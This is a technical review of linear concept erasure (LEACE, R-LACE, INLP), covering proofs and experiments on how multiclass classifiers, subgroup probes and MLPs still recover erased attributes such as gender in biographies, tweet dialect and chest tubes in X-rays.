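Kleindessner and colleagues arrived at equal means by weakening a stricter goal. They first wanted every function of the projected vector to be independent of the group, then limited this to linear functions, and finally replaced independence with zero correlation.

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are identical, so if every linear score is independent of the group, the whole vector is too. The weakening therefore comes entirely from replacing independence with zero correlation, not from the restriction to linear functions. For a balanced concept, it also follows that accuracy-based guardedness with no advantage (a* = 50%) implies full independence, so no classifier of any kind could recover the concept.

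Simai and colleagues aim for independence from the start. Their guarantee applies to a representation that reaches independence in the full population, and they do not claim that training on a finite sample achieves this.

### More than two output classes

With three or more output classes, even a small ε in accuracy no longer limits how much of the concept can leak through the classifier's output. A softmax classifier scores class i above class j when (θ_i − θ_j)·x is positive, so the region where it predicts class i is an intersection of half-spaces. A second linear model can assign several separate regions to the same concept value, and their union can have a shape that no single linear boundary produces.

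Ravfogel and colleagues show this on the four clusters. A four-class softmax classifier can have the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), one for each quadrant. At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier predicts the first class, and by symmetry it assigns each cluster to the class of its own quadrant. The probability of the correct quadrant is σ(2α)², which is 78% for α = 1 and 99.5% for α = 3. A second linear model with a weight of +1 on the classes for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 on the other two then recovers the concept without error from the sign of its output.

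The second model does not need the hard prediction. If it applies the same weights to the softmax probabilities, its score is

p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄ = tanh(αx₁) · tanh(αx₂)

This is a smooth version of the product x₁x₂, whose sign is the concept. A linear model of x₁ and x₂ cannot multiply the two coordinates, but the softmax does so as a side effect of normalizing the scores.

The example works with three classes instead of four. Let u = x₁ + x₂, which is 2 or −2 for one concept value and 0 for the other, and let the class scores be u − 1, 0 and −u − 1. The first class scores highest at u = 2, the middle class at u = 0 and the last class at u = −2, so the middle class contains exactly the points with one concept value. The best possible accuracy on these clusters is 75% with two classes and 100% with three.

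### The general theorem

The four-class construction extends to any set of K hyperplanes through the origin, with normal vectors θ₁, …, θ_K. The hyperplanes cut the space into regions, each on a fixed side of every hyperplane. Ravfogel and colleagues call a distribution *K-Voronoi* if any two points in the same region have the same concept value. They prove that for any such distribution and any η > 0, some multiclass log-linear classifier has I_V(Ŷ → Z) > 1 − η. The maximum for a balanced binary concept is 1 bit, so the predicted class reveals almost everything about the concept.

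The proof builds one output class for each region. Let s_j(k) be +1 if region j lies on the positive side of hyperplane k, and −1 if it lies on the negative side. The weight vector for region j is

w_j = α · Σ s_j(k) θ_k, summed over the hyperplanes k

Now take a point x in region j and compare its score with the score for another region m. Hyperplanes with both regions on the same side cancel. Each hyperplane that separates the two regions contributes 2α|θ_k·x|, which is positive. At least one hyperplane separates them, so class j has the highest score, and the ratio of the two softmax probabilities is

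p_j / p_m = exp(2α · Σ |θ_k·x|), summed over the hyperplanes that separate j from m

This ratio grows without bound as α grows, so the probability of the correct region approaches 1. The printed proof gives the limit of the ratio as 1. This must be an error, because a ratio of 1 would make the two regions equally likely. A second log-linear model then assigns each region its concept value.

In the theorem, the number of classes has to match the number of regions, not the number of hyperplanes. In the four-cluster example, two hyperplanes (the axes) make four regions. With enough dimensions, K hyperplanes through the origin can make 2^K regions, although a classifier needs classes only for those that contain data.

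The purity condition also has to hold for the erased vectors, but in the theorem it applies only to the original ones. An eraser can mix two pure regions by removing the direction that separates them. In the extreme case, a map that sends every vector to zero guards every concept, and no classifier can recover anything from its output, even if the original vectors met the condition.

Purity is a strong assumption for real data, where men and women with similar biographies may have nearly identical vectors. The construction still works with mixed regions but recovers less information about gender. If every region is 90% one gender and the genders are equally common, the predicted region provides 0.53 bits of that information instead of 1.

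The proof never uses the assumption that h guards the concept, so guardedness doesn't prevent the construction, and the same is true of guardedness in accuracy. Suppose a vector consists of 100 independent random signs, and the concept is whether the number of positive signs is even. No linear threshold rule is right more than 54% of the time, so by the 4ε bound the selection rates of any two-class linear classifier differ by at most about 8 points. But a softmax classifier with 101 classes can count the positive signs. If s is their number, the scores ks − k²/2 for k = 0, 1, …, 100 are highest at k = s. A second linear model can then recover the concept by putting positive weight on the even classes.

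The table compares these cases and the earlier variance example. In all of them, the concept is balanced and the class means are equal.

| Representation | Fitted logistic regression | Best linear threshold rule | Output classes that suffice for full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept is sign agreement | 50% | 75% | 3 |
| ±1 in one class, ±3 in the other | 50% | 75% | 3 |
| 0 in one class, −1 or +9 in the other | 50% | 95% | 3 |
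| 100 signs, concept is an even number of positives | 50% | 54% | 101 |

### Two stacked linear classifiers are a small neural network

The stacked pipeline takes K weighted sums of the erased vector, applies a softmax, takes a weighted sum of the results and applies a logistic function, so it is a neural network with one hidden layer of K units. Ravfogel and colleagues trained this network end to end to estimate how much a downstream classifier could leak, and on BERT vectors of biographies a handful of hidden units was enough to recover the concept. *LEACE* notes in a footnote that a classifier stacked on softmax probabilities can recover the concept, but that this setup is not linear.

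Leakage through a multiclass classifier and recovery by an MLP are therefore the same phenomenon. This is consistent with the two-class theorem, because a classifier with two outputs corresponds to a single hidden unit whose output only rises or only falls along one direction of the input. A second linear model applied to that output still has a single hyperplane as its decision boundary. Curved or broken boundaries require at least two hidden units or three softmax classes. Three classes are needed because adding the same number to every softmax score doesn't change the output, which leaves only two independent scores.

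An MLP probe learns its hidden weights by training to predict gender. The 28-class profession classifier has as much capacity as a hidden layer of 27 units, but it learns its weights from profession labels. The multiclass theorem proves that weights that leak the concept exist, but it does not show that training on another task will find them.

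## Experiments with classifiers trained on erased representations

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much information about gender downstream classifiers leak, using BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies. They compressed each vector from 768 numbers to 256 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then removed gender with R-LACE. Logistic regression on the erased vectors predicted gender less than two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender.

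### Ordinary and adversarial classifiers

They then built two kinds of pipeline. In the ordinary pipeline, one log-linear model learns to predict profession from the erased vectors, and another learns to predict gender from the predicted profession alone. In the adversarial pipeline, the two models train together with gender as the only target. The labels that the first model passes to the second no longer stand for professions, and training can assign them in whatever way makes gender easiest to predict.

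The binary test used pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse or surgeon and teacher. The paper mentions 15 random pairs, but its appendix lists 14. For each pair, Ravfogel and colleagues estimated the V-information about gender in the original vectors, in the adversarial labels and in the ordinary profession predictions. The two-class theorem covers only models with rounded probabilities, so they rounded the probabilities after training and repeated the estimate for a range of rounding values. The original vectors held a lot of V-information about gender, the two adversarial labels held less, and the ordinary profession predictions held far less than the adversarial labels.

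The adversarial labels still carried some gender information because R-LACE did not generalize perfectly to held-out biographies. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits a two-class classifier to the linear signal that the eraser leaves.

For the multiclass test, Ravfogel and colleagues allowed 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels and trained each adversarial pipeline for 25,000 batches of 2,048 biographies, about 200 passes over the training set. With 4 to 8 labels, the pipeline recovered gender almost completely. Labellings that leak gender therefore exist for real BERT vectors, and gradient descent finds them when gender is the target. The experiment doesn't show that a profession classifier would find them, because the multiclass pipelines weren't trained on profession labels. Ravfogel and colleagues also include ordinary multiclass classifiers in their description of the method, but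 they report no results for them in the main text or appendix.

Such a result would need a baseline. Many professions are mostly male or mostly female, so even a perfect profession classifier reveals something about gender, and only leakage beyond that amount would be evidence against the eraser. He and colleagues measured this baseline in their November 2026 experiment on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, though for a task with only two classes. Of the images with a chest tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

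They erased the tube with LEACE and trained ordinary classifiers for the diagnosis. The linear classifier's diagnosis score predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909 before erasure and 0.569 after. This agrees with the binary R-LACE test, in which ordinary linear classifiers also leaked little. An MLP trained on the same erased vectors, again only for the diagnosis, produced a score that predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.880. The true diagnosis gives almost exactly the same AUROC, so the MLP's score is no evidence of leakage beyond what the diagnosis itself implies. But the result does show that LEACE kept linear classifiers from using the association between tube and diagnosis without removing it from the vectors.

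### Refitting a profession classifier after LEACE

The 2023 *LEACE* paper does report an ordinary classifier with all 28 professions, but with a different measure. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier labels correctly. Belrose and colleagues computed this rate separately for women and men and combined the differences over the set C of professions:

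GAP = √( (1/|C|) · Σ (TPR for women in y − TPR for men in y)² ), summed over the professions y

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased vectors, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased vectors, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The classifier in the middle row was presumably trained on the original vectors. The text describes it as fitted on the erased vectors, but then reports a refitted classifier. Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 points and restored about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed.

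Some of this may be recovery of gender, but a TPR gap can also arise without it. The gap compares women and men within one profession, and making their overall means equal does not make their means equal within each profession. A refitted classifier can therefore put weight on any remaining direction in which, for example, female and male nurses differ.

But a gap can also appear when the classifier makes no use of gender. Suppose that a classifier recognizes 90% of ward nurses and 50% of nurse managers, and that 80% of female nurses but only 50% of male nurses work on wards. It recognizes 82% of the women and 70% of the men, a gap of 12 points, although its predictions depend only on the kind of work described and would not change if the pronouns in a biography were swapped. An eraser that made the vectors independent of gender would also have to remove much of the distinction between ward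 work and management.

Erasure can also create a new gap by pushing women's scores below men's within a mostly female profession. On the X-rays, the effect was large enough to reverse an existing gap and triple its size. Before erasure, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.063 higher for patients with a tube than for those without. After LEACE and retraining, it was 0.194 lower.

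The gap metric in the LEACE paper squares each difference, which hides its direction. Before refitting, a profession's gap still had a correlation of 0.392 with its share of women, down from 0.867 on the original vectors, so some of the pattern remained. The paper gives no such correlation for the refitted classifier, and that classifier's gap of 0.158 could combine leftover bias with overcorrection. The experiment shows that measuring fairness before refitting can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show how much of the returning gap comes from recovered gender information.

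*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, October 2026) reports similar damage. Pont and Garth trained linear task classifiers on erased vectors and measured accuracy in the four groups formed by combining task label and concept. After LEACE, accuracy on the surgeon and nurse biographies from Bias in Bios fell from 78.8% to 59.5% in the worst group and from 96.8% to 76.6% overall. On bird photographs, with the background as the erased concept, worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. But LEACE helped on a set of tweets, where worst-group accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.5%.

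### Leakage once the task label is known

A downstream user often has the task label, since a biography usually names the person's profession. The user can then look for gender among nurses only, or among surgeons only, where equal overall means give no protection. He and colleagues show why by splitting the covariance that LEACE sets to zero. Let W be 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and let q be the share of surgeons. Within profession w, let μ_w be the mean vector, ρ_w the share of women, and c_w the covariance between the vector and gender. Then

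Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

LEACE makes the sum zero, but the three terms can cancel each other without being zero themselves.

Gender differences within professions can cancel out when they have opposite signs. Suppose surgeons and nurses are equally common, half of each are women, and one coordinate of the vector is +1 for female surgeons and male nurses and −1 for male surgeons and female nurses. The coordinate averages 0 for each gender, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A linear probe fitted only to surgeons then predicts gender without error, and so does one fitted only to nurses, with its sign reversed. This can happen even though gender and profession are independent.

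When gender and profession are associated, the formula gives the subgroup result again, because the last term is nonzero unless profession is no longer linearly readable. The single direction that LEACE removes combines the difference between genders with the difference between professions. Any part of the within-profession gender difference that points in another direction stays in the vectors.

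Pont and Garth measured this on four datasets. They took frozen vectors from BERT or the image network ResNet-50, reduced them to 128 dimensions and erased the concept. They scored a probe's leakage as 100 × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1), where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two concept classes, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They kept only settings in which a single linear probe for the concept had a leakage below 10. They then fitted a separate linear probe within each task class and used the true task label to choose between the two probes at test time. They also trained an MLP on all the vectors, without the task label.

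| Data (erased concept) | Linear probes within classes, original vectors | Linear probes within classes, after LEACE | MLP, original vectors | MLP, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 85.7 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| Surgeons and nurses (gender) | 98.6 | 95.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Tweets (dialect) | 61.8 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Online comments (mention of gender or sexual orientation) | 51.9 | 33.4 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

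R-LACE's figures were all within half a point of LEACE's. The leakage of 95.1 for the biographies corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 97.5%, so a linear probe can still recover gender from the erased vector when it is known whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse. In this subset, 88% of people are male surgeons or female nurses, so the covariance formula predicts strong leakage. The bird figures are less certain because the smallest training group contains only 56 photographs.

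Linear erasure removed little of the total leakage measured by the MLP. On the tweets, for example, this leakage fell by less than one point. Pont and Garth also passed the vectors through a small network, trained to separate the task from the concept, before applying LEACE. On the online comments this reduced leakage within task classes from 33.4 to 10.2, but MLP leakage was slightly higher, at 37.8. A low score on one of these tests is therefore not evidence of a low score on the other.

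In the chest X-rays, the same leakage reveals past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis and used an MLP could distinguish patients with a tube from patients with the same diagnosis and no tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. An attacker limited to logistic regression reached 0.606. He and colleagues also tested a method that uses each image's tube label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without a tube, which amounts to the label-dependent shift in Oracle LEACE. After this subtraction, the MLP attacker's AUROC within diagnoses was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original vectors, depending on the image network. Part of the average difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it separates patients with the same diagnosis by whether they have a tube.

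A linear eraser can target the within-class covariances c₀ and c₁ instead of their weighted sum. He and colleagues call this task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), and it removes at most two directions. On the X-rays, it reduced the linear diagnosis classifier's loss in AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042. TC-LEACE deliberately does not equalize the overall means, so the diagnosis classifier's output again contains as much information about tubes as the association between tubes and diagnosis implies. Nonlinear attackers still reached 0.767 within diagnoses.

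### Leakage from finite samples

Some linear leakage has nothing to do with the task label and comes only from the difference between sample means and true means. Suppose the vectors have d dimensions, rescaled so that each has variance 1, and let δ be the true difference between the class means. With n₁ and n₀ examples of the two classes, the eraser sees δ plus an error e whose expected squared length is about

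d · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

This equals 4d/n when the n examples divide equally between the two classes. The eraser removes the direction of δ + e. Since δ is the removed vector minus e, the part of δ that survives is about as long as e when δ is much longer than e. The leftover signal then depends on the sample size and the dimension, and hardly at all on how strongly the network encoded the concept. He and colleagues give the same scaling with d/n.

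In their experiments on celebrity faces, they fitted LEACE for each pair of attributes on roughly 93,000 images, represented as 768-dimensional vectors. Linear attackers trained and tested on photographs of other people reached an AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554. The formula gives a squared distance of 4d/n = 0.033 between the class means, or a distance of 0.18 standard deviations. The best linear score for two Gaussian classes that far apart has an AUROC of 0.55. The close match is partly luck, because an attacker has to learn the leftover direction from its own sample, which lowers its AUROC, while rare attributes and repeated photographs of the same person make the eraser's error larger than the formula suggests, which raises it.

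By the same formula, keeping the best linear AUROC on new data below 0.51 would take about 2.4 million balanced examples for a 768-dimensional vector. That threshold is strict, and in the face experiments linear classifiers recovered little compared with MLPs, which reached AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903 on the same vectors.

The leftover is much larger when the sample size is not far above the dimension. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes an experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 4,096-dimensional vectors. The concept was which of two described situations is more pleasant. The experiment fitted the LEACE eraser on about 6,850 examples, half of the training set. After erasure, a linear classifier trained on the same half performed at chance, while one trained on the other half did better than chance. The sampling error, 4d/n, is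 2.4 here. Before erasure, the best linear classifier was about 83% accurate, which for Gaussian classes corresponds to a squared distance of 3.6, so the sampling error was of the same order as the concept's whole linear signal.

A rare class has the same effect even in a large dataset. Only about 100 of the X-ray patients used to fit each eraser had a tube but no collapsed lung. In 768 dimensions, the error term for that group is above 7, more than the squared distance of 5.4 between two Gaussian classes that a linear probe separates with an AUROC of 0.95. TC-LEACE has to estimate a direction from this group alone. On new patients without a collapsed lung, a logistic regression attacker reached 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE.

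To separate this sampling error from the leakage that can remain when overall means are equal, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same vectors the attacker would receive, so that LEACE's guarantee held exactly on those vectors. A logistic regression attacker given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

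Sampling error also affects the downstream classifier. He and colleagues used the equal-means condition to predict that LEACE would lower the linear diagnosis classifier's AUROC by 0.153 through comparisons between patients with and without a tube. The measured drop was 0.128, because the means were not quite equal on new patients and the classifier kept some of the association. When they added the measured difference in means to the calculation, the prediction was within 0.002 of the measured drop.

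## What nonlinear probes read from linearly erased representations

Nonlinear probes are the most direct test of what a linear eraser leaves behind because they are trained on the erased concept itself. A downstream classifier is trained on a different task, so it recovers the concept only to the extent that the task involves it. Given enough data, nonlinear probes usually recover most of the concept, but both their successes and their failures need to be interpreted carefully.

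### The standard test

Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Run a frozen network on labelled inputs, save the vectors from one layer, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Fit the linear eraser on the training set and apply it to all three sets.
3. Train a new nonlinear probe on the erased training vectors, and stop when its accuracy on the validation set stops improving.
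4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test set, and compare it with the majority baseline and with an identical probe trained on the unerased vectors.

The probe is usually an MLP with one hidden layer. Some experiments use a kernel classifier instead, such as a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel. This classifier scores a new vector x by its similarity to training vectors x′:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

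Testing erasure requires a new probe. Some erasers train against their own classifier, which can fail to recover the concept from the final vectors even when a classifier trained from scratch succeeds. Elazar and Goldberg found this in 2018 with text networks trained to hide demographic attributes, and later experiments have also trained a new probe after erasure.

Both comparisons in the last step matter because an accuracy of 84.5% against a baseline of 50% could mean either that the eraser removed much of the concept or that the probe's accuracy was not much higher before erasure.

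Avitan and colleagues fit the eraser and the probe on the same training vectors. The erased classes have exactly equal means on those vectors, so whatever the probe recovers is nonlinear. Someone with other labelled data could also use the linear signal that sampling error leaves behind, which this test misses. That signal could be large, because the training sets contain 7,200 vectors of 896 to 5,376 numbers each. By the 4d/n formula, the squared distance between the class means on new data would be about 0.5 for the smallest model and 3 for the largest.

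### Results before 2025

In the 2020 INLP paper, after INLP was applied to words' GloVe vectors, a linear classifier identified the words as male-biased or female-biased with 49.3% accuracy, but an MLP with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. In the 2022 R-LACE paper, an MLP and a Gaussian-kernel SVM each had more than 90% accuracy in recovering gender from GloVe vectors after erasure.

LEACE has not changed the picture. It makes a smaller edit than INLP and leaves more for a nonlinear probe to use.

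### Measurements since 2025

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEACE on three datasets. The first contains GloVe vectors for 21,996 male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. The second is Bias in Bios, represented by BERT vectors. The third, DIAL, contains 176,000 tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English, where dialect serves as a stand-in for race. The tweet vectors come from a version of DeepMoji fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. They trained MLP probes for up to 20 passes over the data and averaged the results over five runs.

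Avitan and colleagues covered more models with smaller samples. They took vectors from the middle layer of 13 Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender in the biographies, sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and safety (whether a response to a user is safe). They also erased each of the 40 facial attributes in CelebA from the vectors of CLIP, an image model. Their probe was an MLP with 128 hidden units, trained for 200 steps.

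The table gives test accuracy in percent. The figures for the 13 models are averages. Avitan and colleagues plot the accuracies before erasure instead of listing them, so those cells are blank.

| Concept and vectors | Majority baseline | MLP before erasure | MLP after LEACE | Points above baseline after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of words, two groups (GloVe) | 50.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 46.3 |
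| Gender of words, three groups (GloVe) | 33.3 | 100.0 | 81.1 | 47.8 |
| Gender in biographies (BERT) | 53.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 45.1 |
| Dialect of tweets (DeepMoji) | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 34.5 |
| Gender in biographies (13 language models) | 53.9 | | 74.3 | 20.4 |
| Sycophancy (13 language models) | 56.0 | | 69.3 | 13.3 |
| Safety (13 language models) | 51.0 | | 73.2 | 22.2 |
| 40 facial attributes (CLIP) | varies | | varies | 6.4 |

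In the first four rows, the probe kept most of its lead over the baseline after LEACE. The lead shrank by about 2% for the biographies, 7% for word gender with two groups, 9% for the tweets and 28% for word gender with three groups, where the probe also has to tell neutral words from the others. The edits to the tweet and word vectors were nearly as small as the edit to BERT's vectors. LEACE removed one of 300 dimensions from the tweet vectors and two of 300 from the word vectors.

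Across the 39 combinations of language model and concept, the MLP probe was still 18.6 points above the baseline on average after LEACE, and it came within half a point of the baseline in only five. After INLP, the average gap was about 14 points, and the probe fell to the baseline in seven or eight combinations. The INLP average is probably too favourable, because INLP produces a series of edits and Avitan and colleagues report the one with the least leakage on the test set among those that did not harm a second concept too much. LEACE produces a single edit, so its results involve no such selection.

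The two papers report different results for gender in the biographies. The MLP reached 98.6% on BERT's erased vectors but averaged only 74.3% on those of the newer models. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained on about 260,000 biographies for up to about 10,000 steps, while Avitan and colleagues used a different layer and trained on 7,200 biographies for at most 200 steps. Because of these differences, the results do not show that the newer models store gender in a form that is harder to recover. Even with the short training, the probe reached 88.9% on Llama-3.2-3B. A longer run on more data might close much of the gap, but neither paper reports one.

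The 6.4-point average for facial attributes comes from very uneven results. After LEACE, the probe was 40.0 points above the baseline for wearing lipstick, 37.3 for male, 30.3 for smiling, 25.0 for heavy makeup and 21.7 for high cheekbones. These five account for 60% of the total across all attributes. For 16 others, including bald, mustache and pale skin, the probe was within half a point of the baseline.

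### Signal in the class variances

Part of the remaining signal lies in a few directions along which one class varies more than the other. To find these directions, Avitan and colleagues subtract the covariance matrix of one class from that of the other:

ΔΣ = Σ₊ − Σ₋

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀΔΣv is the variance of the positive class along v minus the variance of the negative class. The eigenvectors of ΔΣ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the directions where the variances differ most. Avitan and colleagues project out the top two after applying LEACE.

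The four-cluster example shows how much this can do. The cluster centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the other, so

ΔΣ = [[0, 2], [2, 0]]

The difference between the two classes' covariance matrices has eigenvalues 2 and −2, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first class varies only along (1, 1) and the second only along (1, −1). If the clusters occupy two coordinates of a longer vector, projecting out both directions moves all four clusters to the same point, so no probe can separate them.

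On the language models, this step cut average leakage from 18.6 points to 8.9, but its effect varied widely by concept. For sycophancy, the MLP's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 56.3%, reaching the baseline in 12 of the 13 models. For safety it fell from 73.2% to 62.5%, and for gender only from 74.3% to 68.7%. In Mistral-7B, an extreme case, the MLP predicted sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE and fell to the 55.1% baseline after the further projection, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 85.1% to 81.5%.

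Avitan and colleagues' description of sycophancy as already solved by linear erasure is right for LEACE with the extra projection. INLP also removed nearly all of the signal in most models, but LEACE alone clearly did not.

Sycophancy may resemble the four-cluster example, because an answer is sycophantic when it agrees with the user's stated view. If a model stores the user's view along one direction and its answer along another, sycophancy depends on whether the two signs match. Nobody has tested this explanation. The projection lowered accuracy on the answer itself by only 0.9 points on average, which counts against the explanation unless the answer is also stored elsewhere.

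For all three concepts, the drop in accuracy shows that the signal lies in two directions but does not prove that the probe was using variance. Projecting out a direction removes everything stored along it, including differences in higher moments.

For gender and safety, much of the signal lies elsewhere. Removing three or more eigenvectors did not reduce leakage further and began to damage the other concepts. The rest of the signal may lie in higher moments, or 7,200 examples may be too few to estimate any but the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix with up to 5,376 rows. Saillenfest and Lemberger's results on BERT also suggest that gender is spread over many directions. After they applied LEACE and removed 17 more dimensions, chosen to hide gender from nonlinear probes, an MLP still predicted gender with 97.1% accuracy.

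### A stored concept or a good guess

A successful probe proves that the vectors contain information about the concept. Let q(z | x) be the probability that a probe gives to label z for the erased vector x. Its average loss on new data is never lower than the true uncertainty about the label, so

I(r(X); Z) ≥ H(Z) − E[ −log q(Z | r(X)) ]

Every probe that beats the constant guess in this loss therefore gives a lower limit on the Shannon information that survived the erasure.

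When a nonlinear probe recovers a person's gender after linear erasure, the network may have computed gender and kept the result in its vectors. It may also have kept only the person's job, hobbies and way of writing, from which a strong probe works out the gender. Both explanations produce the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show what the network stored. The difference matters for claims about what the network represents and for using erasure to find out what a network relies on, but not for hiding gender, because an attacker can use either route.

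Jourdan and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier guessed gender very well from biographies without gender words. Its score is not a baseline for the BERT result, because the classifier was trained end to end, while a probe on frozen vectors can use only what the vectors retain. But its success shows that much of the recovery could come from ordinary content.

The GloVe result is probably a clear case of this. The dataset labels each word by projecting its vector onto a gender direction, so accuracy before erasure is 100%. LEACE gives all three groups the same mean along every direction, including this one. The MLP then has to infer the group from other properties of the word vector, such as its closeness to words about sport or fashion. Its 96.3% accuracy reflects strong correlations between word meanings more than a separate code for gender.

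Researchers use several controls to narrow down what a successful probe means.

Testing a probe on inputs it has not seen rules out memorised labels as the explanation for its accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger report accuracy on held-out test sets, as do Avitan and colleagues. But held-out accuracy cannot show whether the representation still stores the concept or the probe is guessing it from correlated content, which is just as useful on new biographies as on old ones.

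John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes of word properties such as part of speech. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be class 3, and train the same probe on these labels. The network cannot have stored the random labels, so a high score means that the probe recognises individual words and has learned a label for each. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones *selectivity*. They found that MLP probes were much less selective than linear probes with about the same accuracy on the real labels.

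A control with random labels matters when part of speech is erased, because the same words occur in the training and test sets. A nonlinear probe could identify the word from the erased vector and predict its usual tag. The control adds little for biographies, because each text normally occurs once. Random labels on the training texts then carry no information about the test texts, so control accuracy would stay near chance for a probe of any size.

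**Description length.** Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed this measure for probes in 2020. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the sender divides the data into blocks and sends the first block without help from a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. The sender then trains a probe on the blocks sent so far, uses its probabilities to encode the next block, and repeats this to the end:

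L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1), summed over i

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. The total is small only if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. Description length therefore distinguishes a concept that is easy to extract from one that takes a lot of data to learn, even when the final accuracies are the same.

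LEACE raised the description length of gender on 100,000 biographies from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, or from about 0.03 to 0.16 bits per label. Accuracy changed by less than a point, so the effect of the erasure is easier to see in the description length. But 0.16 bits is far below the one bit per label that a sender would need without the vectors. For the GloVe words, the description length rose from 0.1 to 3.5 kilobits.

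On the tweets, the description length rose from 136.2 to 190.0 kilobits, but sending the roughly 160,000 training labels without any probe would take only about 160 kilobits. A probe that is right 84.5% of the time should not make the message longer. Overconfidence could explain the extra length, because a label to which the probe assigned a 1% probability takes 6.6 bits to send. The values are therefore useful for comparing vectors from the same dataset, but not as absolute amounts of information.

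A very large probe could carry out steps that the network never did, so recovery by a small probe is better evidence that the concept is easy to extract from the representation. For gender in BERT, this evidence is strong, because Ravfogel and colleagues' adversarial pipeline recovered it with the equivalent of a handful of hidden units. Such a small network could do little elaborate inference, though BERT itself may already have combined the clues to gender.

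None of these controls tests whether a probe recovers the erased concept through a particular correlated property, such as profession. An experimenter can test this by measuring recovery among people who share the same profession. The chest X-ray study by He and colleagues did a similar test by running attacks within each diagnosis, which showed that the MLP was not relying only on the diagnosis. This method works only for labelled properties, and vectors also contain many unlabelled ones.

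### When the probe finds nothing

A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on how much information a representation contains about the concept. If the probe does no better than a constant guess, that bound is zero, which holds for any representation, whether or not it contains the information. The information could be absent, or the probe could be the wrong type, too small, or badly trained.

In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the MLP predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the baseline. Avitan and colleagues then projected out the two variance directions as well, and a new MLP reached 60.6%. The projection's output depends only on the vectors it edits, so it cannot have added information about gender, and the first probe must have missed a signal that was already there. With 2,400 test examples, chance variation is about one point, too small to explain the difference.

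The other probes on this model were also unreliable. LEACE raised their measured accuracy by 3.5 points on profession and 3.8 points on response helpfulness. An edit that only discards information should not improve the best possible accuracy, so the probes on the original vectors had probably not reached it.

Different types of probe can also detect different amounts of leakage. Simai and colleagues erased dialect from tweet vectors with their own nonlinear method, then tested three types of probe against a majority baseline of 50.1%. An MLP reached 52.9%, an SVM 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training vectors, 57.3%. Testing with only the MLP would have missed more than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour classifier detected.

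Simai and colleagues also test for dependence between the vectors and labels without training a classifier. They use a kernel statistic called HSIC, which, with a suitable kernel, is zero in the full population only if the vectors and labels are independent. They then shuffle the labels many times to find how large the statistic gets by chance. A result within the chance range does not prove independence, since detecting a weak or complex dependence may take a larger sample.

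Some dependences are hard to learn even when a network of modest size could compute them. In the example of 100 random signs, a network with about a hundred hidden units can compute the concept. But gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning such parity rules from examples, so an ordinary MLP probe would probably stay at chance. Belrose and colleagues' encrypted label is an extreme case of the same problem.

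### Where recovery is weak

A low score on a rare attribute is partly due to how researchers measure leakage. About 2% of the faces in CelebA are labelled bald, so always answering "not bald" is right 98% of the time. A probe can beat this only by identifying faces that are more than 50% likely to be bald. Suppose a feature in the erased vectors marks 10% of the faces, including all the bald ones. A marked face then has a 20% chance of being bald, so the best guess is still "not bald" for every face, and accuracy stays at 98%. The feature still provides about half of the information about the label, and its AUROC is 0.96.

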